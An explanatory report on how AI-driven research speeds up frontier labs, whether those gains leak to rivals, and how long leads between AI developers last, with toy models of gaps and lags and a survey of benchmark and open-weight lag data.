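# Do AI research gains made inside one company leak to its competitors?

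## What does it mean for AI research gains to compound in private, and to leak?

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use those models to do part of the research behind the next ones. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them by training the model, which means computers run vast amounts of data through it and adjust the weights until it performs better. The chips and chip-hours this takes are called "compute". Progress used to depend on compute and a small number of very expensive researchers. If models can take over some of the researchers' work, the company with the best model may also improve its model fastest, and its competitors may be unable to keep up.

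Much AI research happens out of public view. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. Research gains *compound* when a better model speeds up the research that produces the next, still better model. A *leak* is any transfer of a research gain to a competitor, whether or not it is lawful or intended, so published papers and stolen files both count. If a rival makes the same discovery independently, that is not a leak, although the two cases can look identical from outside.

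There are two ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader. The *lag* is the calendar time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between them at one moment. A leader that speeds up gains more capability per month, so the gap can grow while the lag stays the same.

### How a model speeds up the work on its successor

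Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes most AI research as a grinding search for small gains from tweaks to a model's architecture (the layout of its internal computation), better training data, and better software for running the training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks the process into steps. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs during training, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the others.

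Much of this is software engineering, which current models do well. Developers run them as agents, which use tools in a loop to write code, run it and read the results, for minutes or hours at a time. At OpenAI in January 2026, most of the agents' output went to research and infrastructure code. By August that category had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning was still a minimal share. Models also help to make training data. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck described a loop in which one model generates data for the next.

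All this work produces *algorithmic insight*, knowledge of how to get more capability from the same compute, such as a training method, a data recipe or an architecture change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the gain a "compute multiplier". According to Hyperdimensional, he estimates that human-driven research at a single company multiplies efficiency about fourfold a year. *Effective compute*, the usual measure of a developer's training capacity, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used.

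AI research gains can compound because a better model can help build its successor. Suppose a new model cuts the work on the next one from twelve months to eight. If every later model cuts the time by the same third, the next two generations take a little over five months and then about three and a half. But if good ideas become harder to find and each model helps less than the one before it, the interval might settle at seven months. Two researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discuss this feedback in their summary of a paper they wrote with seven other economists on the economics of "recursive self-improvement". They avoid that phrase as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from models to research and others only to growth without human help. Instead, they ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They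 are least sure how much a rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Shortages of data, compute or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, though the researchers do not find the evidence for any such limit overwhelming.

Human review is already one limit on how fast AI research gains can compound. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that agents at Anthropic write code faster than people can review it, so review has become the constraint. This is a case of Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs as before, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Speeding up half the work, by however much, can therefore make the whole at most twice as fast.

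### How far this has gone

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) already described AI systems as "increasingly integral parts" of the research pipeline at leading companies. Almost all the numbers since then come from the companies themselves.

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind that term, which the research institute Epoch AI devised and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic said the share Claude leads was under 1% in February, while the Reuters text in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now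 leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March, so the rise took about half a year on either account. Anthropic put more than 90% of its research work at AL3 or above as of August, and none of it at AL5. It derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal documents, and they measure AI's involvement in the work rather than its contribution to research progress.

OpenAI's self-reported figures measure how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio counts work OpenAI hands to agents, not researchers whom agents could replace. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at list prices. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined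 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics.

The effect on competition depends on how much faster the models improve, and the closest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. Using the company's own version of a composite benchmark index, they estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR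 was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributed about 80% of the change to AI but called that figure a guess. The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow; Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists both caveats.

Anthropic had been more cautious in its public documents. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model), it judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system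 card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, which doesn't rule out a doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. METR's number is higher because it also includes models that Anthropic had not released.

That history is a reason to discount the cautious statements somewhat. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below two and described a speed-up above two as plausible. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. There is more reason to discount the enthusiastic numbers. In informal polls that METR treated as very weak evidence, Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model put their own productivity at around twelve times what it would be without AI. Even if they were right, Amdahl's law implies a smaller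 overall effect. If agents do 55% of the work twelve times faster and the rest is unchanged, the overall pace only about doubles. The evidence best fits a rough doubling on well-specified tasks, mostly but not wholly due to AI, though the true figure could be well above or below that.

### What can leak, and what nobody can copy

A competitor could in principle obtain any of these:

- Algorithmic insights. They are the lightest cargo, since the core of a method may fit in a few sentences.
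- Data and training environments. An environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring in which a model practises. Both are files, if sometimes enormous ones.
- Weights. A copy performs exactly as well as the original, given chips to run it on. Some developers give theirs away: an *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download.
- Outputs. Any customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is *distillation*; the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student. Most developers hide or summarise the *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer.
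- Know-how. Part of it is *tacit knowledge*, skill that its holders cannot fully write down and that passes mainly through practice and personal contact.

Chips, by contrast, can't be copied, though a rival can buy its own. A running fleet of agents can't be copied either, because each agent occupies chips while it works. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. OpenAI's heaviest 10% of users each consumed more than $7,000 of model time a day. This computing capacity keeps its value whichever model runs on it. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, other models took over about 85% of the chip allocation that Astra lost within the workloads OpenAI analysed.

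A competitor might acquire a company's research results or its research speed. A result, such as a finished method, gives a one-time boost. Research speed is the rate at which a company produces results, and it depends on a strong internal model, the chips to run many copies of it, and people who know how to direct them. A rival that receives all of the leader's results some months late still does not work at the leader's pace.

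Research speed can leak to some extent, though, because the way a company organises agent-driven research is itself know-how. Anthropic apparently thinks so, since it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the material commercially sensitive, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so its motives were mixed. His statement is evidence of what an insider believes would leak, but it doesn't measure how much faster a rival would go.

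The episode also shows that a leak to competitors differs from disclosure to the public. The public learned something important from METR's headline number, but rivals gained little they could copy. A stolen file would give rivals a lot to copy without informing the public of much.

### One discovery, four routes

Suppose a company's internal agents find a training method that halves the cost of a training run. The company can then do a $200 million run for $100 million, or still spend $200 million and get twice the effective compute. At Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain per year, that doubling equals about six months of ordinary human-driven progress. What would a rival gain if the method leaked?

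An engineer who leaves for the rival brings the idea and the knowledge that it works, so her new colleagues don't have to wonder whether it will and can avoid many dead ends. If she worked on it closely, she also knows which settings ruin a run and what a healthy run looks like. Assuming she takes no files, she arrives without the code, the experiment logs or the agents, so the rival has to rebuild the method in its own software and test it at scale. If agents ran most of the experiments, some of the practical detail is only in their logs and she never learned it, a complication that earlier technologies did not have.

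A paper reaches every competitor at once, but it gives them only a written description of the method, perhaps with measurements of which parts matter, and none of the tacit knowledge. AI agents may shorten the work of turning that description into a working method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. That ability helps competitors only if the code and data are available, and a company with a $100 million secret has little reason to release them.

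If the company publishes nothing and only sells the better model it trained with the savings, the rival can see that the model is good and perhaps that it is cheap, but a low price could equally come from cheaper chips or a thinner profit margin. The rival can train a student model on the better model's answers and gain some of its capability. This doesn't give the rival the method, so its own next training run costs as much as before.

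What a rival gains from theft depends on what is stolen. The code repository contains the method in working form, so a competent rival could be using it sooner than by any other route, although it would still have to adapt the code to its own chips. The weights contain the finished model but not the recipe for making it. If that model runs the leader's research agents, the rival can put as many of the same agents to work on its own research as its chips will support. This gives the rival part of the leader's research speed, which the code can't provide, but that gain becomes outdated when the leader trains its next model.

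### Two expectations

Some people expect such gains to stay private and accumulate. Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the nonprofit Forethought Research, argued in Transformer in 2025 that once internal systems drive most research progress, companies may gain more from keeping their best models to themselves than from selling access to them. A company can use each discovery immediately, while a rival must wait for it to leak and then rebuild it. AI agents also don't take what they know to a rival by changing jobs, and as they take over more of the work, fewer people may know how any one result came about. The expectation that gains will accumulate in private underlies fears of a fast *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate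 all rivals.

The opposite expectation is that the gains spread within months, because researchers change jobs, products go on sale, and a rival that knows something is possible can skip much of the search. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, doubted in the same article that companies were withholding much better models, because investors value companies on their visible technical edge. "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it," he said. Most of the researchers interviewed thought that the best internal models were one release ahead of the public ones. Davidson could accept that as a description of 2025, since his argument is about what happens when the incentives change.

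Developments since then have not settled the matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training had finished between July and October 2026. A company would have such a backlog if it hoarded its models, but also if it tested them for a few months before sale. If gains spread quickly, other developers should speed up soon after the leader does. METR's speed-up estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This difference doesn't establish that a gain stayed at Anthropic, because METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A rival's speed-up wouldn't establish a leak either, because a rival with its own fleet of agents would speed up even if nothing leaked.

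## Can a leader pull ahead even if everything it learns leaks?

A leader can pull further ahead even if a rival gets everything it learns some months later. If the leader's research speeds up, it gets more done in those months. Two small models work this out with invented numbers, as illustrations rather than forecasts.

Both measure capability in *years of ordinary progress*, where one unit is the amount the leading models improved in a typical year before AI did much of the research. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use nearly the same unit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a gap of one unit is roughly a tenfold gap in effective compute, and a gap of two units is roughly a hundredfold gap.

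### Everything leaks after six months

In the first model, the follower does no research. It copies all of the leader's progress with a six-month delay, so the gap between them is always what the leader has achieved in the last six months.

If the follower stays six months behind, the gap in progress still grows as the leader speeds up. At ordinary speed, six months is 0.5 years of progress, or roughly a threefold gap in effective compute. At three times ordinary speed, it is 1.5 years of progress, or roughly thirtyfold, and at ten times, it is 5 years, or roughly a hundred-thousandfold. Describing the follower as "six months behind" would be accurate in all three cases but would miss the widening gap.

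When the leader triples its ordinary speed, the follower spends the next six months still receiving results from the slower period, so the gap widens. Then the faster results begin to arrive, and the gap holds steady at 1.5 years of ordinary progress. The follower now improves as quickly as the leader, but it depends on the leak and would stop improving if the leak stopped.

### A follower with research of its own

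Real followers do their own research, and they copy some things within weeks and others never. The second model allows for this. Let G be the gap, gL the leader's speed and gF the speed the follower could manage alone, all in years of ordinary progress (per year, for the speeds). Let λ be the catch-up rate, the proportion of the gap that copying closes per unit of time. Then the gap changes at the rate

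gL − gF − λG.

The leader's faster research widens the gap, and copying narrows it. A bigger gap leaves more to copy, so the two effects eventually balance at G = (gL − gF)/λ, where gL and gF are the leader's and follower's own research speeds and λ is the rate of copying. Dividing this gap by the leader's speed gives the follower's lag in years, (1 − gF/gL)/λ. If λ is 2 a year, copying alone would halve the gap about every four months.

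| Leader's speed gL | Follower's own speed gF | Catch-up rate λ | Gap, in years of ordinary progress | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 months |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 5 months |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.42 | 1.7 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.25 | 1 month |

In the first two rows, only the leader speeds up. The gap grows fivefold, while the lag grows from three months to five. The gap has no upper limit, but the lag can't exceed 1/λ, here six months, however fast the leader becomes, because a follower with no useful research of its own would settle at that lag.

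A more modest speed-up has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the leader's speed rose from 1 to 1.9, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, and the follower's two rates stayed at 0.5 and 2, the gap would nearly triple, from 0.25 to 0.7. The lag would grow by about six weeks, which would be hard to detect in noisy benchmark data.

The last two rows allow for the possibility that AI speeds up copying as well as research. Ignoring this probably favours the leader too much. With the copying rate λ at 6, the gap falls from 1.25 to 0.42. If the follower's own research also triples in speed, the gap returns to its starting value of 0.25 and the lag is only one month, because all three rates have tripled and the whole race runs three times as fast. So a general speed-up doesn't by itself help the leader. It helps if the leader's research gains more from AI than the follower's research and copying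 do.

I would be cautious about assuming that copying keeps pace, though.

 Part of it depends on people changing jobs and on training runs finishing, and neither gets faster just because agents write code faster.

### When the leader keeps accelerating

So far the leader has moved from one constant speed to another. If its speed keeps rising, the gap keeps growing. Suppose the leader's speed doubles every year and the follower always copies everything after six months. The gap is 0.42 when the leader works at ordinary speed, 0.85 after one year and 3.4 after three. In the second model, the catch-up rate would also have to double every year to hold the gap steady. Starting from λ = 2, which halves the gap every four months, copying would need to halve it every two weeks by the end of the third year.

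The leader can keep accelerating only if AI's help with research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) uses one number to describe this: r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means everything except the chips, and it doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

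Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (two, six, then eighteen), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, each takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the number of researchers mathematically reaches infinity after eight months. These cases correspond to an r of about 0.6 and 1.7. The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes as long as the last.

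Software progress can be fast at first even if it eventually fizzles out. If r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. A follower six months behind would see a large gap open, then narrow as the leader slowed.

Nobody knows whether r exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition. They double it because better training also makes models more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing in their scenario, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because some of the remaining gains would be gone by then. Each adjustment changes the estimate by more than the 0.2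 that separates the result from 1. Their 60% probability that progress would accelerate summarizes the argument reasonably well, but it is more a judgement than a measurement.

Applying r to a single company is also a problem, because the image-recognition estimate relates progress to the number of researchers in the whole field, at a time when they read each other's papers. A company that relied on its own agents would need them to replace the ideas it used to get from outside.

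*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a different objection, to models that treat better AI as equivalent to more AI. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If this distinction matters as much as the example suggests, a follower can't always make up for weaker AI by running more copies of it.

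### How large the gap could get

The Forethought simulation has one developer and no rivals, but its results can also be used to answer a question about followers. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. From then on, compute stays fixed and people never pause the work. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, before any further acceleration.

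Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten would. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. A follower that copies everything after a fixed delay trails by exactly the progress the leader made during that delay. These are therefore also the chances that a follower with a one-year or four-month delay would, at some point, be at least three or ten years of progress behind.

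Faster leaks do less to narrow the leader's gap when so much of the progress comes in a short burst. If progress moves at a constant speed, cutting the leak delay from twelve months to four cuts the gap by two thirds. In the simulation, which has such a burst, the same change lowers the chance of a gap of three years or more only from about 60% to 40%.

Most of that burst seems to come from the initial jump in speed. At the median values, each doubling of software makes the next only about 3% quicker, so a leader could build a very large gap even if r were barely above 1 or somewhat below it. The gap would also be temporary. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 years' worth of progress before it reaches its limits, and the follower would reach those limits one delay after the leader.

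The time each loop takes may limit the burst further. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that progress can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless this "generation time" rapidly approaches zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Davidson and Houlden found almost the same results when they included retraining in their model, but they assumed that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. That assumption meets Ord's condition, so their result doesn't show that a company could keep shortening its training runs in practice.

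The same lag in months also spans more generations when the leader produces new models faster. If the leader produces a new model every four months, a follower six months behind is one and a half generations behind. If the leader produces one every month, the same follower is six generations behind.

### How strong the loop is now

Newer economic models include more than software in the feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes research in one sector helping research in another, and higher output paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic feedbacks together overcome diminishing returns. The model represents the feedbacks as a matrix, whose entries give the percentage by which a 1% increase in one accumulating input, such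 as algorithms or compute, raises the growth of another. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies itself, exceeds one.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The wider system could therefore cross the threshold even if software research alone did not. For a single company, the economic feedback would come from sales, as revenue from a better model buys chips. Leaks could weaken this feedback if rivals used them to take the leader's customers.

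Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how strong the loop is today. They count an acceleration as self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. For the software loop, they multiply three quantities:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so they set this to 1.
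- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- the number of index points that come from greater algorithmic efficiency. They estimate about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold increase.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each index point to add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

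Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per index point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from a recent model, and the index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when estimates of the benefit were not clearly above zero. Spreading the gain over those 16 points gives the 9% figure. On these numbers, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it would need.

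The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the result of the same calculation to only 2% to 4%. But the 9% is an average over a period when the benefit was rising, and the latest model may add more per point than earlier ones. The two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but weak evidence about the next year.

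One experiment suggests why extra agents might not be enough. Agents working to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first. Their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people's returns diminished much more slowly.

A loop below the threshold can still produce a growing gap, as the constant-speed examples showed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in capability and power. But their model has no flows between firms, so it can't be used to estimate how much of an acceleration a leader would keep. The term "direct spillover" in their equations refers to past discoveries making later ones easier or harder, not to leaks to a competitor.

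### When leaks run both ways

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) does include those flows. It gives each developer a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number measures how much an improvement helps later research relative to how much harder that research has become. The effect of a small improvement grows over successive rounds of development if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Other numbers measure how much one developer's improvement helps another developer.

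If two identical labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7, an advance that stays private fades. If each lab also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, a shared advance has a combined number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so it grows, although neither lab could sustain that growth alone. Any difference between the labs has a number of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and quickly disappears. In this example, leaks keep the labs level and also cause an acceleration that wouldn't happen if both labs kept their advances secret.

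Burtsev's own scenarios have the same pattern. With weak exchange, closed labs gradually diverge, and the first takes about six years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. With strong exchange, the first lab takes under three years, even though every lab puts in 20% less effort. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the specific durations mean little. The mechanism is still a useful correction to the two models above, in which the leader learns nothing from its followers. A real leader probably does learn from them, so sealing itself off could slow it down.

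### What would have to be measured

If a leader doesn't learn from its rivals, whether it can pull ahead depends on the catch-up rate λ, the ratio gF/gL of the follower's own research speed to the leader's, and r, which determines whether the leader's speed keeps rising. The lag depends on λ and gF/gL. While the leader's speed is steady, the gap is the lag multiplied by that speed.

Nobody has measured λ directly, and we can't infer it from a measured lag. A three-month lag could mean that the follower does no useful research but copies very quickly, with λ = 4. It could also mean that the follower copies slowly, with λ = 1, and does its own research at three quarters of the leader's speed. The two followers would look the same on a chart of benchmark scores. If the leader stopped every leak, the first follower would stop progressing, while the second would continue at three quarters of the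 leader's speed.

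## How long do leads between AI developers last?

Most published estimates of the lag between AI developers fall between three and seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long a lead in released models lasts.

Most estimates compare open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

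For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these samples, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag rose from four months to six.

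The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that the gap is widening. In October 2025, Epoch described the gap as about 7 points, similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 tables, those two models are only 3 points apart, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in. The 7-point and 8-point gaps are therefore on different scales.

### Turning months into capability

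Since September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a four-month lag should equal a little under 5 points, but the measured gap was 8 points, or about seven months. Most of the discrepancy comes from the generous test behind the four-month figure. The stricter test's six-month lag converts to 7 points.

Eight points is about 0.6 years of ordinary progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, that is a nearly fourfold gap in effective compute. The confidence interval alone gives a range of threefold to sixfold, and the tenfold figure is also uncertain. The conversion also assumes the leader's pace stays steady.

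A single release can change the result a lot. On 15 July 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch's data was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was 10 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, and the frontier had passed GLM-5.2's level eight months earlier. The next day, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 and planned to release the weights later that month. The gap fell to 5 points and the lag to a little over four months.

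### How long a record lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

These figures count models rather than companies, so OpenAI replacing its own model looks the same as a rival overtaking it. Epoch's scores can also be used to calculate how long each record stood before another company beat it, and how long before an open-weight model did. The table covers records since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

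| Record-holder | Released | Days until another company scored higher | Days until an open-weight model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | Sep 2024 | 130 (DeepSeek-R1) | 130 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Dec 2024 | 104 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 220 (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Mar 2025 | 16 (o3) | 116 (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Apr 2025 | 216 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 286 (Kimi K2.5) |
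| o3-pro (OpenAI) | Jun 2025 | 161 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 231 (Kimi K2.5) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 103 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 256 (Kimi K2.6) |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Oct 2025 | 42 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 195 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov 2025 | 23 (GPT-5.2) | 240 (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Dec 2025 | 126 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 217 (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | 112 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 161 (Kimi K3) |
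| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Mar 2026 | 96 (Claude Fable 5) | none by 2 August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | 47 (Claude Fable 5) | none by 2 August 2026 |

(The 104 days for o1 differ from the 98 above because Epoch's two datasets give Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly different release dates. The last column counts only models that Epoch labels as open-weight.)

The median record stood for a little over three months before another company beat it. Open-weight models took about seven months, nearly twice Epoch's headline lag. Part of the difference again comes from the generous test, but the two numbers also measure different things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, defines a backward-looking gap as how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the present frontier. Epoch's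 lag is a backward-looking gap, while the table gives forward-looking gaps, which nobody can know until the follower catches up. No open-weight model had yet caught up to the two newest records.

Some of these durations depend on small differences in score. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in July 2025, and a slightly higher score would have cut o3's lead from 216 days to 84. When Epoch published its count of leaders, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, but the later data reversed the order.

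Companies have kept the lead longer than individual models have. OpenAI held first place for about seven months from April 2025, fell behind Google for three weeks, and then led for another six months. During both periods it kept replacing its own best model, so the seven-week median partly reflects how often OpenAI releases a new best model.

### Lags in particular skills

Lags can be longer in a single skill than in an average over many benchmarks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months. The estimated lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

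The low end of AISI's headline range comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The high end comes from simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months, which is outside the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

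AISI also warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

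The size of a lead depends on which skill is measured, as Kimi K3 shows. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that, ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on key benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not test the cyber capabilities Amodei meant. The UK and US government institutes jointly tested K3's hacking ability and found it "significantly below" that of the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

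The newest figures are at the upper end of the usual range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and a lag of about 7 months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. These figures don't establish that the gap has widened since AISI's estimate in July, because Epoch used different tests and even two broad indexes can disagree by this much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which is 3.4 months older, on the index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored more than 4 points below GPT-5.4, and the frontier had passed GLM-5.2's level about seven months before its release.

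### Why matching a result costs less than reaching it first

Catch-up efficiency is the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing result falls. If the requirement falls by a factor of e each year, a follower with C times less compute than the leader used must wait

ln C / ln e

years before it can afford to match that result, assuming its own compute stays the same. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the wait is about two years if the requirement falls threefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold, and under seven months if it falls sixtyfold.

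Published estimates cover that range and more. Epoch AI found figures from 1.1 to 300 times a year in a survey of the literature. The survey's author guessed about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50, but said the guess might change from day to day. Eth and Davidson consider the commonly used figure of 3 too conservative.

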